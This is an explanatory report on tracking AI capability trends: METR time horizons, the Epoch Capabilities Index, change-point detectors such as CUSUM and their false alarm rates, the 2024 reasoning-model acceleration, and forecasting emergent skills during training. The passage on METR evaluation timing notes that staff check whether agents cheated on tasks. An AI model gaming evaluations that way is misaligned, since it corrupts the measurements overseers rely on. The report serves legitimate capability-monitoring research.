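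How fast agents' time horizons appear to grow depends on the success rate used to define them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, from March to October, agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we fit METR's curve through the middle of each range, the 50% horizon (the task length at which agents succeed half the time) rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes. The 80% figures are very rough because there are only two ranges and neither includes tasks under two hours, but they suggest that agents were succeeding on much longer tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. A record of only one horizon would miss one of these two results.

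### How the ECI joins benchmarks

The ECI doesn't use human times at all. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which sets out the method behind it, predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α depends on how similar the benchmark's questions are in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large and scores rise quickly once models reach that level. For example, with α at 8, a rise of 0.5 in C takes a score from 12% to 88%. At the paper's estimated pace of 0.55 units a year, this would take 11 months of steady progress.

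Models that have taken several benchmarks link the benchmarks' scales. For example, suppose model X scores 50% on an easy benchmark, model Z scores 50% on a hard one, and model Y takes both, scoring 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, Y's capability is 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 3 units harder, and Z is 3 units more capable than X, even though X and Z never took the same benchmark.

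The link weakens as Y approaches the top of the easy benchmark. Going from 97% to 99% represents as large a gain in C as going from 50% to 75%, so two faulty questions in a hundred can greatly change the C implied by a score. Few models do well on new benchmarks, by contrast, so the difficulty of these benchmarks is uncertain and, according to the paper, probably somewhat overestimated.

The paper estimated every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, so a monitor that followed this rule could not add a new model until it had scores on four. To fix the scale, the paper set the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's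 is 2.65. Epoch AI publishes the index on a different scale with larger numbers. Because the fit uses all the data at once, new scores for one model can also change the estimates for others.

The ECI and the time horizon agree fairly well. A formula fitted to part of METR's data converts one to the other:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The time horizon estimated from the index is 181 minutes for GPT-5, which lies between METR's estimates of 138 minutes on the original suite and 214 minutes on the revised one. The index accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85), compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. This agreement makes it less likely that either trend is an accident of task selection, although both records contain a lot of software work.

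Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 reported a record ECI of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it a week later. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Naam cites a rule of thumb that 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, which would make the increase from 169 to 174 one doubling. But that rule is based on models METR could measure, and applying it to Fable 5.2 means extrapolating well beyond them.

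A single score doesn't show differences between skills. The same paper found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. A high ECI also doesn't guarantee that a model can do useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard expected of an employee.

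### What a lasting test series would need

Extending METR's record with longer tasks requires people to attempt those tasks first, to establish how long they take. In the 2025 study, only 286 of 558 human attempts on the longer task sets succeeded. At that rate, timing one success on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require about 98 attempts, or roughly 3,100 hours of skilled work if people who fail spend as long as those who succeed. At $150 an hour, the rate METR has assumed for researchers elsewhere, that comes to about $470,000. Doubling the length of the longest tasks extends the test's range by roughly one doubling, which models would cover in three months at the pace since 2024.

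A continuous service would therefore have to plan new tasks before models can complete even the hardest ones in the current suite. It would also have to keep most tasks secret, because companies can train on public tasks, deliberately or not. Secrecy also depends on the companies that run the models, so METR requires providers of open models to keep no data from tests that use its private tasks.

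Repeated runs show how reliable an agent is, but they can't replace a wide range of tasks. On tasks of about 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. More runs on the first two groups would have added almost nothing. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

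The service would also have to control the test set-up. When METR moved to different testing software in January 2026, its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks rose from 122 minutes to 164, while its estimate for o3 fell from 94 to 78. Some of this was chance, but o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with the old software. Many scores in the ECI come from outside sources that tested different models in different ways. Computing budgets also affect scores. A fixed budget makes models comparable over time, but it may understate a new model's ability. Running each model once with a fixed budget and once with a generous one would show whether a higher score came from a better model or from more computing.

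Rerunning old models is the best check on all these changes, because if a two-year-old model suddenly scores higher, the test has changed. METR could re-estimate only 14 of its 33 models in January, in part because some were no longer available and others needed major changes to the software around them. The maintainers of a long-running series could use open-weight models as fixed reference points, since anyone can keep a copy, and ask companies to preserve access to a few of their own models. Whenever the tasks changed, the maintainers would run the old and new suites on the same models and report both trends.

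Timing is harder to control, because companies release models when they choose. A METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, including repairing broken tasks and having people check whether agents cheated. METR does not promise to test every important model. A detector has few data points and loses one whenever a model goes untested, so a monitoring service would need enough staff to test every frontier release, and preferably access before release.

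METR is also trying measures that don't need an ever-growing supply of tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors spent about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models started from the same record and could spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best, Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster. A score in dollars has no ceiling like the one at 16 hours. But METR has tested the measure on only one contest so far, and the human costs come from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates.

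In another pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to work with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each person had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Repeating the experiment with each new model, and with an Opus 4.6 control group every time, would give a series of results measured in hours. However, every measurement needs human volunteers or staff, and the task stops being useful once the program can't be made any faster.

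OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a measure that needs neither tasks nor people. Perplexity is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores also depend on how a model divides text into pieces and on its training data, which makes different companies' models hard to compare. Perplexity also covers only pretraining. OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so anyone relying on perplexity would have missed most of the progress from reasoning models.

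## How soon can a change of trend be detected?

Even with a good record of capability, detecting a change of trend requires a test that can distinguish a real change of pace from a few lucky scores. In simulations by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, such a test detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in more than a third of simulated histories that contained none. When the researchers ran the test on real scores, the acceleration of 2024 fell just short of their threshold.

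### One line or two

The simplest approach looks back over the whole series and asks whether one straight line describes it adequately or whether it needs a bend. The formula for a line with one bend is:

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − T)

Here b is the old slope, T is the date of the bend and c is the change in slope after it. If T were known, ordinary least squares would give the other three numbers. Since it isn't, a computer fits the line for each of thousands of possible dates and keeps the date with the smallest squared error.

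A line with a bend always fits the data at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit alone does not show that the trend has changed. Analysts therefore compare the two using scores that penalize each extra parameter. Two common scores are AIC and BIC, and BIC's penalty is larger when there are eight or more data points.

Epoch AI applied this method to 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 had set a new high on the ECI. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend, and April 8, 2024 gave the best fit. The slope was 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 after it. Adding the bend lowered AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0 (lower is better). These scores imply that the bend removed about 42% of the squared error, more than the 21% needed to lower AIC and the 28% needed to lower BIC.

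AIC and BIC favor a bend too easily here because they treat its date as one ordinary parameter. Searching 5,000 dates makes it more likely that random variation will look like a bend, and the standard penalty is too small to account for that. The best fix is to generate many artificial series with no bend, run the same search on each, and count how often the improvement is as large as in the real data. Epoch AI instead resampled its real data 2,000 times, and the bent line scored better 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC. The result therefore doesn't depend on one or two models, but this check doesn't give a false alarm rate.

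Resampling also showed that the data only loosely constrain the size and date of the speed-up. The 90% interval for the size ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. The search excluded the first and last tenth of the dates, because a slope fitted to one or two points means little. That is sensible for studying past trends, but the newest models matter most for a warning system.

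### Alarms that update with each score

Sequential methods start from a known trend and revise their verdict whenever a new score arrives. The best known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It adds up how far each score lies above the old trend, after subtracting a small allowance:

new sum = max(0, old sum + excess − allowance)

The method raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit. Before any change, the excesses average zero, so subtracting the allowance keeps returning the sum to its floor of zero. Without the allowance, chance would eventually carry the sum past any limit. After a real change, the excesses average more than the allowance, so the sum climbs.

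Suppose an index rises by 14 points a year and about seven models a year set a new high, so each adds 2 points on average. Scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. Just after the fourth new high the pace doubles, which puts the next three true values 2, 4 and 6 points above the old trend. With an allowance of 1 point, the calculation might go like this:

| New high | Excess over old trend | Excess minus allowance | Running sum |
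|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −2.5 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 3 | +3.0 | +2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 (pace has doubled) | +1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | +5.0 | +4.0 | 4.5 |
| 7 | +5.5 | +4.5 | 9.0 |

An alarm with a limit of 3 sounds at the sixth new high, about three and a half months after the trend changes. A limit of 8 delays the alarm to the seventh new high, at about five months. A limit of 1.5 would have caused a false alarm at the third new high, before the trend changed.

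The next table shows the long-run trade-off. The false alarm figures come from a standard approximation, and the delays leave out measurement error.

| Limit | Average time between false alarms | Delay if the pace doubles | Delay if the pace rises by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3 years | 3.5 months | 7 months |
| 8 points | 48 years | 5 months | 8.5 months |
| 12 points | 370 years | 7 months | 10 months |

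In the table, raising the limit from 3 to 8 delays detection by less than two months. But the table's figures are correct only if the analyst knows the old trend exactly, which is never true of AI. If the real slope is 16 points a year and the analyst believes it is 14, the sum passes 3 at the eighth new high, within 14 months, even if the scores are measured perfectly and the trend hasn't changed. Raising the limit only postpones this false alarm.

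Bayesian online detection replaces the limit with a probability. It keeps a list of hypotheses (no change yet, a change one score ago, a change two scores ago, and so on) and gives each a weight. When a score arrives, the method multiplies each weight by how well that hypothesis predicted the score. The example above can be simplified to one possible change, a doubling of the pace just after the fourth new high, with an initial probability of 2%. The fifth score is 1 point from both predictions, so the probability stays at 2%. The sixth fits the doubled pace 20 times as well as the old one, which raises the probability to 29%, and the seventh raises it to 95%.

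A probability that the trend has changed is easier to act on than a yes-or-no alarm, and it shows how fast the evidence is building up. But calculating it requires assumptions about how often changes happen and how large they tend to be. AI has perhaps one well-documented change of pace in its recent history, so those assumptions are close to guesses.

### How a detector performed on simulated data

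*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested a detector on simulated histories in which the timing and size of the change were known. Model capabilities rose by about 0.55 units a year, the paper's estimate of the real pace, until a set date such as the start of 2027, when the pace jumped by some factor. Benchmarks kept getting harder at the old rate. A typical history covered ten years, with 600 models and 30 benchmarks. Each model had scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers discarded scores below 5% or above 95%, which carry little information.

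The detector's only input was the benchmark scores. It estimated capabilities from them, as the ECI does, and then fit a line with one bend to the estimates for the frontier models. It reported an acceleration if the ratio of the slope after the bend to the slope before it exceeded a threshold.

The researchers varied the size of the acceleration (2, 4 or 8 times), the amount of noise (from half to four times a baseline level), and the share of models that accelerated. At baseline noise, with every model accelerating, the detector found a doubled pace within two to three months. Noise mattered most, with detection taking 4.1 times as long on average at the highest level as at the lowest. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did (the paper's appendix puts the smaller share at 10%). The size of the acceleration hardly mattered, which surprised the researchers.

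The estimate of two to three months uses a noise level that seems realistic, but it assumes more informative models than are really released. In the paper's example, random scatter has a standard deviation of 0.05 units, or about five weeks of progress. The 13 models that set new highs on the ECI from September 2024 to June 2026 scatter around their trend by about 1.2 points, which is also roughly a month of progress. However, the simulation includes about 60 new models a year, all scattered closely around one trend, so 15 informative models arrive in three months. Most real models trail well behind the frontier, and only about seven a year set a new high. Also, if one company pulls ahead by using its own AI for research, the more likely case is that only a minority of models accelerate.

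False alarms are the bigger weakness. In histories with no acceleration, the detector reported one 38% of the time on average, and from 14% to 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. This is probably partly because the search for a bend can select a recent date and fit a steep line to a few scores that were high by chance.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that such an alarm is right. This example assumes a 10% chance that an acceleration is under way and a detector that catches 90% of real ones (the paper gives no figure for this). In 1,000 cases, there would be 100 accelerations, and the detector would catch 90. At a 38% false-alarm rate, it would also raise 342 false alarms in the other 900 cases. An alarm would therefore be right 90 times out of 432, or 21% of the time.

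| False alarm rate | Chance of a real acceleration after an alarm | Chance of one if there is no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 42% | 1.3% |
| 38% | 21% | 1.8% |
| 54% | 16% | 2.4% |

An alarm raises the chance that the trend has changed only from 10% to 20%, so it can justify little more than another round of tests. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because it lowers that chance to about 2%. The false alarm rate would have to fall to 10% for an alarm to be right half the time.

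If a second detector's errors were independent of the first's, alarms from both would raise the probability to 38%. In practice, two detectors that use the same benchmarks will often make the same errors. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* recommends its method only for flagging possible accelerations for further study, and suggests that established sequential methods such as CUSUM might reduce false alarms.

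### The acceleration of 2024

The researchers also ran the detector on real scores. It estimated that the trend changed in April 2024 (a caption in the paper gives March), when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95. The threshold was a factor of 2, so the detector did not flag the change, even with more than a year of later data.

The shortfall of 0.05 is too small to make much of, but it shows why the choice of limit matters. If the limit equals the size of change one wants to catch, random error will push the estimate below it about as often as above, so the alarm will miss about half of such changes however long it waits. A limit of 1.5 would have caught this change, but it would also have raised even more false alarms.

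Reasoning models are the usual explanation for the acceleration, but OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024, five months after the April date. The method may explain the gap, because it fits a line with one bend, which can change slope but can't jump. Epoch AI has since fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, and on September 12 the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the other. If we extend both lines backward, they cross in early February 2024. A continuous line has to start rising faster before a sudden step to reach the higher level, so this method will tend to date the step some months too early.

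The separate lines also give the best evidence that reasoning caused the change, because companies released both kinds of model for about five months. The frontier rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. GPT-4.5, a large model without reasoning that OpenAI released on February 27, 2025, scored 137.6, when the reasoning trend was at 143.8. Anything that sped up AI as a whole, such as more money or better chips, should have raised GPT-4.5's score as well.

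After GPT-4.5, though, Epoch AI counts every model as a reasoning model, so the comparison ends there. From then on, "reasoning model" in these data means little more than "recent model", and the steeper slope could be partly due to other changes that winter.

The same data suggest that an alert monitor could have noticed the change about three months after the release of the first reasoning model, which agrees well with the simulations. On the day of its release, o1-mini was 4 points above the line for other models, which is inside the 90% range for the next new high on that line. The full version of o1, released on December 17, was 8.4 points above the line and well outside the range, making it the first score that clearly broke the old trend.

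This estimate overstates how well a monitor would have done, because the line and its range use scores up to February 2025. In September 2024, a monitor using today's index would have had five earlier frontier scores since GPT-4. A line through those five rises by only about 2 points a year, because four of them fall within four months of 2024. Forecasters who extrapolated the broader trend at that time did better, but their forecasts for the following year were still somewhat too low.

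### Why the shape of the curve stayed open

Progress might speed up smoothly rather than at a bend, and then there would be no break date to find. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight candidate curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks.

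| Curve | What it implies |
|---|---|
| One straight line | no acceleration |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | a jump and a new slope |
| Line with at most one bend, if BIC favours it | a new slope from some date |
| Log-augmented line | very gentle, continuing acceleration |
| Quadratic | slope rises at a steady rate |
| Power law | slope keeps rising, by an amount that depends on the fitted power |
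| Exponential | slope grows by a fixed percentage a year |
| Hyperbola | capability reaches infinity on a finite date |

A flexible curve can closely fit past data and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024 and measured the curve's errors in predicting later scores. Then it added one more score, fitted the curves again, and repeated this to the end of the series. This procedure, called expanding-window validation, tests how well each curve would have predicted later scores from a series of past dates. Epoch AI chose in advance to judge the curves mainly on their errors over the six months following each of those dates.

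It also prepared the data in four ways and reached the same main conclusions each time. One way fills in a value for every day by drawing lines between new highs, because companies that release models more often can otherwise seem to be improving faster.

On three measures, separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. Epoch AI compared the curves by repeatedly leaving out one score (or a tenth of the daily values), and kept any curve that beat the best one in at least 5% of these trials. So many curves passed that Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

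More careful statistics would not have helped much, because the curves hardly differ over the period for which data exist. The ECI rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026. A quadratic whose slope climbed from 12 to 16.4 points a year would produce the same total gain and stay within 0.7 points of the straight line, which is less than the 1.2-point scatter of individual models. One year after the data end, the quadratic would be 4 points higher than the line, and the gap would keep widening.

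The winning curve also relied on hindsight. Someone has to decide that a new class of model has arrived before a computer can fit a separate line to it. That is easy in 2026, but in the autumn of 2024 it would have been a guess based on two new models from one company. Epoch AI concedes that its label for the class covers several changes that came within a few months of each other: models wrote out their reasoning, developers let them compute for longer on each question, and reinforcement learning took up more of their training.

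WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fitted its data best. This may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on working under such limits. But the WeirdML index had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change might not have been detected.

The three measures overlap, so the result is less broad than three out of four suggests. The mathematics index draws on MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and a set of mock olympiad problems, all of which were also among the 38 benchmarks that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combined. Of the three, only METR's time horizon has its own collection of tasks, and these are mostly software work.

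The evidence for the acceleration comes largely from mathematics and programming. Computers can check mathematical answers and test programs, which makes these fields well suited to reinforcement learning, and companies have deliberately focused on them. Legal arguments and project management can't be checked automatically in the same way. Epoch AI warns that progress in such work may not have sped up as much, but it had no long benchmark series to test this. This gap matters a lot for anyone using the ECI to measure AI's general ability, but hardly affects monitoring for cyberattacks or automated AI research, since both consist mainly of programming.

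### Do public data show another break in 2026?

In the public index, the first half of 2026 looks like a continuation of 2025. In its September update, Epoch AI found that 13 successive new highs, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, lay close to a straight line. The largest deviation was about 2 points below the line.

The autumn results are harder to interpret. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2's record score of 174 was above the trend for earlier reasoning models. The trend stood at 167.9 on the model's release date, November 9, so the score was 6.1 points above it, or about five months of progress. They called the result notable but "just one data point".

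The CUSUM described above, with an allowance of 1 point, was almost zero after Fable 5. Fable 5.2 raises it to between 5 and 8, depending on how we treat GPT-6 Astra, which set a new high between the two. The sensitive alarm, with a limit of 3, would have gone off in November. The cautious alarm, with a limit of 8, would not have gone off, or only barely.

This calculation again treats the old trend as exact. Epoch AI's prediction range, which allows for errors in the trend and in the scores, runs from about 164 to 174 for November 9. Fable 5.2's score is right at the upper edge. If the old pace had continued, a new high would have had about a 5% chance of reaching that level. GPT-6.2 Astra's similar score a week later makes a fluke in a single model less likely, though an error in the hardest benchmarks could have raised both scores.

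Changes in the index itself add to the doubt. Lee gave Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but by November the score had been revised to 169. That difference is equal to 11 weeks of progress. The original score would have put Astra close to the old trend, and the revised one puts it above. Astra also scored 170 on mathematics alone and 164 on software engineering, where the older Fable 5.1 had 167. Someone tracking only mathematics and someone tracking only software engineering could have reached opposite conclusions about the same release.

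Days before Fable 5.2 came out, Epoch AI replaced the statistical method behind the ECI. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new method, which gives better-founded uncertainty ranges and the probability that one model is stronger than another. For instance, Astra has a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1 but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. These probabilities are useful for a detector, which would otherwise treat every new high as genuine. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the change moved scores for models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average.

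Within two weeks, Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, pointed out a possible flaw in the treatment of perfect scores. On an S-shaped curve, a score of 100% implies infinite capability, so analysts must replace it with a slightly lower one. Using 99.9% instead of 99% raises the implied capability by half. Perfect scores are most common among the strongest models, so this choice could affect the models that determine whether there is a break in the trend.

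If the excess is real, it could be a one-off jump or the start of a steeper trend. A line from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 rises by 27 points a year, about twice the old rate, but a single jump of 6 points followed by a return to the old rate fits just as well. The scores predicted by these two explanations diverge by about 1.1 points a month. Because each measured score has an error of about 2 points, public data probably won't show which explanation is right before the spring of 2027.

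The combined revenue of AI companies, a measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks, can grow faster even when no single company's growth speeds up. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 for which there were figures. But OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and the total speeds up because Anthropic is becoming a larger part of it. If OpenAI grows at a constant 3.5-fold a year and Anthropic at a constant tenfold, the total grows 4.8-fold when Anthropic has a fifth of the revenue and 6.8-fold when it has half. A capability index could mislead in the same way if a fast-improving company took over the frontier from a slower one.

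Public data alone therefore justify further investigation but do not yet establish a second break in the trend. METR's much firmer estimate that the pace at Anthropic has roughly doubled draws on newer models that the company has not released, as a summary by the website Globaia notes. Tests of public scores cannot include those models.

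## Can sudden gains be detected or predicted during training?

Public scores appear when a company releases a model, but the model acquired many of its abilities weeks or months earlier. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. Testing each checkpoint as soon as it is saved could cut the delay in detecting new abilities from months to days. If something measurable inside the model changes before a new skill appears, developers could also use that change to forecast the skill. One forecasting method has passed blind tests on very small models, but the skill it predicts is far simpler than anything a frontier agent does.

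### Why a smooth loss can hide a new skill

During pretraining, developers mainly watch the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text across a large sample. The loss usually falls along a smooth, predictable curve, even when individual skills appear abruptly.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model learns many separate units of knowledge or skill, starting with the ones it needs most often. The model either has a unit or lacks it, so it gains each one abruptly. But it gains them at different times, so its average loss falls smoothly.

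To test the idea, they trained small networks on 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, the network receives a string of 100 bits and must compute whether three particular bits add up to an odd or an even number. The most common puzzle makes up about 35% of the examples, and the hundredth most common about one in 1,800. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat at first and then dropped, but the overall loss followed a smooth curve. When a network's accuracy on the hundredth puzzle rises from chance to near-perfect, the overall loss falls by only about 0.05% of its starting value.

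The pattern is less clear in real language. Michaud and colleagues found that in the Pythia family of public language models, some word predictions improved in a single step as models grew, but most improved in several stages. They infer that most predictions draw on several skills at once.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether such jumps are real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and then improved sharply. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance at judging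 whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture was the cause, but Google's PaLM later did better than chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change of architecture.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from how researchers scored answers. An addition problem usually earned credit only if every digit was right. When Schaeffer's team counted correct digits instead, scores rose steadily with model size, as Quanta Magazine reported.

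The same arithmetic applies to agents, whose tasks consist of many steps. If every step must succeed and errors are independent, the chance of completing the task is the chance of completing one step raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
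| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% |

On a 20-step task, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds 12% of the time. At 95% it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Halving the error rate per step from 20% to 10% adds 11 points to task success, and halving it again to 5% adds 24. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) derives the same pattern from a smooth law for single pieces of text, and finds that the curve bends more sharply for longer sequences.

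If success on a long task depended only on the error rate per step, a monitor could measure that rate and calculate how often an agent would complete longer tasks. For example, if the error rate started at 10% and halved every four months, success on 20-step tasks would rise from 12% to 36% after four months and 60% after eight.

But steps are rarely equally hard. Suppose an agent has 99% reliability on 19 steps and 1% on the last. Its average reliability is 94%, which would imply 30% task success if all steps were equally reliable, but it actually succeeds 0.8% of the time. Once the agent learns the last step as well as the others, task success jumps to 82%, while the average reliability rises by only five points. Agents can also notice and repair their own mistakes, so a monitor should count a step as failed only if the agent doesn't recover.

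Later work showed that scoring explains only some of the jumps. Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that exact-match scoring can hide gradual improvement, but they also found jumps on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) still saw sudden improvement on two such tests when they used a continuous score, the probability a model gave to the correct answer. They add that policymakers often care about all-or-nothing outcomes. A cyberattack that completes 19 of its 20 steps has still failed, and the gradual improvement that precedes a success gives warning only if somebody measures it.

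Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that sudden gains also depend partly on luck. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add numbers longer than those in training and one that could not. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but anyone who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump. Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they used a continuous score.

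They saw the same split in 80 copies of a 500-million-parameter language model, each with part of its network reset at random before further training. When 10% of the new training data came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, some copies scored near 0% and others 25% or more. Random guessing scores 25%, so the low group had not learned to answer in the required format. A jump from near 0% to 25% mostly shows that the model has learned this format, but someone monitoring training could easily mistake it for new knowledge.

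If chance partly determines whether a model gains a skill, a forecast from smaller models should be a probability, such as a 70% chance that the next model will have the skill. A company that trains one model at frontier scale can't check such a forecast by repeating the run.

### From the loss curve to the inside of the model

A sudden change in the slope of the loss is the easiest signal to monitor, because developers already record the loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the best-known case. Partway through training, language models learn to continue repeated sequences. For example, after seeing A B C and later A B, they predict C. Learning this skill, which researchers call induction, leaves a small bump in the loss curve. Most new skills affect too little of the total loss to leave a bump, so the absence of one is almost no evidence that a model hasn't gained a new skill.

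Testing one skill at every checkpoint shows much more. For induction, researchers compare the loss on the 500th token (piece of text) of a passage with the loss on the 50th. The difference shows how much the model gains from the extra context. In the models studied, this difference changes abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the point in training when Pythia models first solved a small repetition task. They studied five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size and 154 checkpoints per run. For each run, they tested a checkpoint in the middle, discarded the half that could not contain this point, and repeated, which takes about eight tests instead of 154. Some of the smaller models never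 learned the task, but all 20 models of the two largest sizes did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied from run to run. The probability of the right answer usually stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, up to 1,000 training steps apart. Testing every checkpoint would have detected the skill but given no advance warning.

Partial-credit scores are meant to fill this gap, with mixed results. Counting correct digits revealed steady progress on addition problems. But *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) found that in small models learning induction, the slow improvement before the jump had no relation to when the jump came (a rank correlation of −0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match).

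Skill tests and partial-credit scores also miss skills that nobody thought to test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a method called POLCA that avoids this problem by grouping training examples whose losses fall at the same time. Each group points to something the model has just learned. But POLCA finds the change only after it has happened, and someone still has to work out what the examples in a group have in common.

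The most detailed signals come from interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Language models contain attention heads, components that determine which earlier words the model uses to predict the next one. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that could do a task and inserted them into the previous checkpoint, which could then do most of the task. The missing patterns had therefore been the bottleneck, so there is good reason to look for early signs of them.

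In several cases, researchers have seen internal structures form before the skill they support appears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that nearly all of this evidence is retrospective. Researchers first identify the finished mechanism and then trace it back through saved checkpoints. This method doesn't show whether anyone could have recognised the structure at the time, or how often similar structures form without producing a skill.

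### A forecast that passed blind tests

Howe's July 2026 paper addresses these gaps. It uses an early sign to predict when a model will learn induction. The sign is a previous-token head, an attention head that attends to the word just before the current one. Induction depends on this head because, to continue the sequence A B, a model has to find what followed B last time.

Howe trained 45 transformers (the standard type of language model) on an artificial language with repeated passages. The full model had two layers and, judging by its width, one to two million parameters. Thirty of the models could learn induction. Howe made this impossible in the other 15 by removing all repetition from the training data (10 runs) or leaving out the second layer (5 runs). These blocked runs are the most useful part of the design, because measuring false alarms requires runs in which the model never learns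 the skill.

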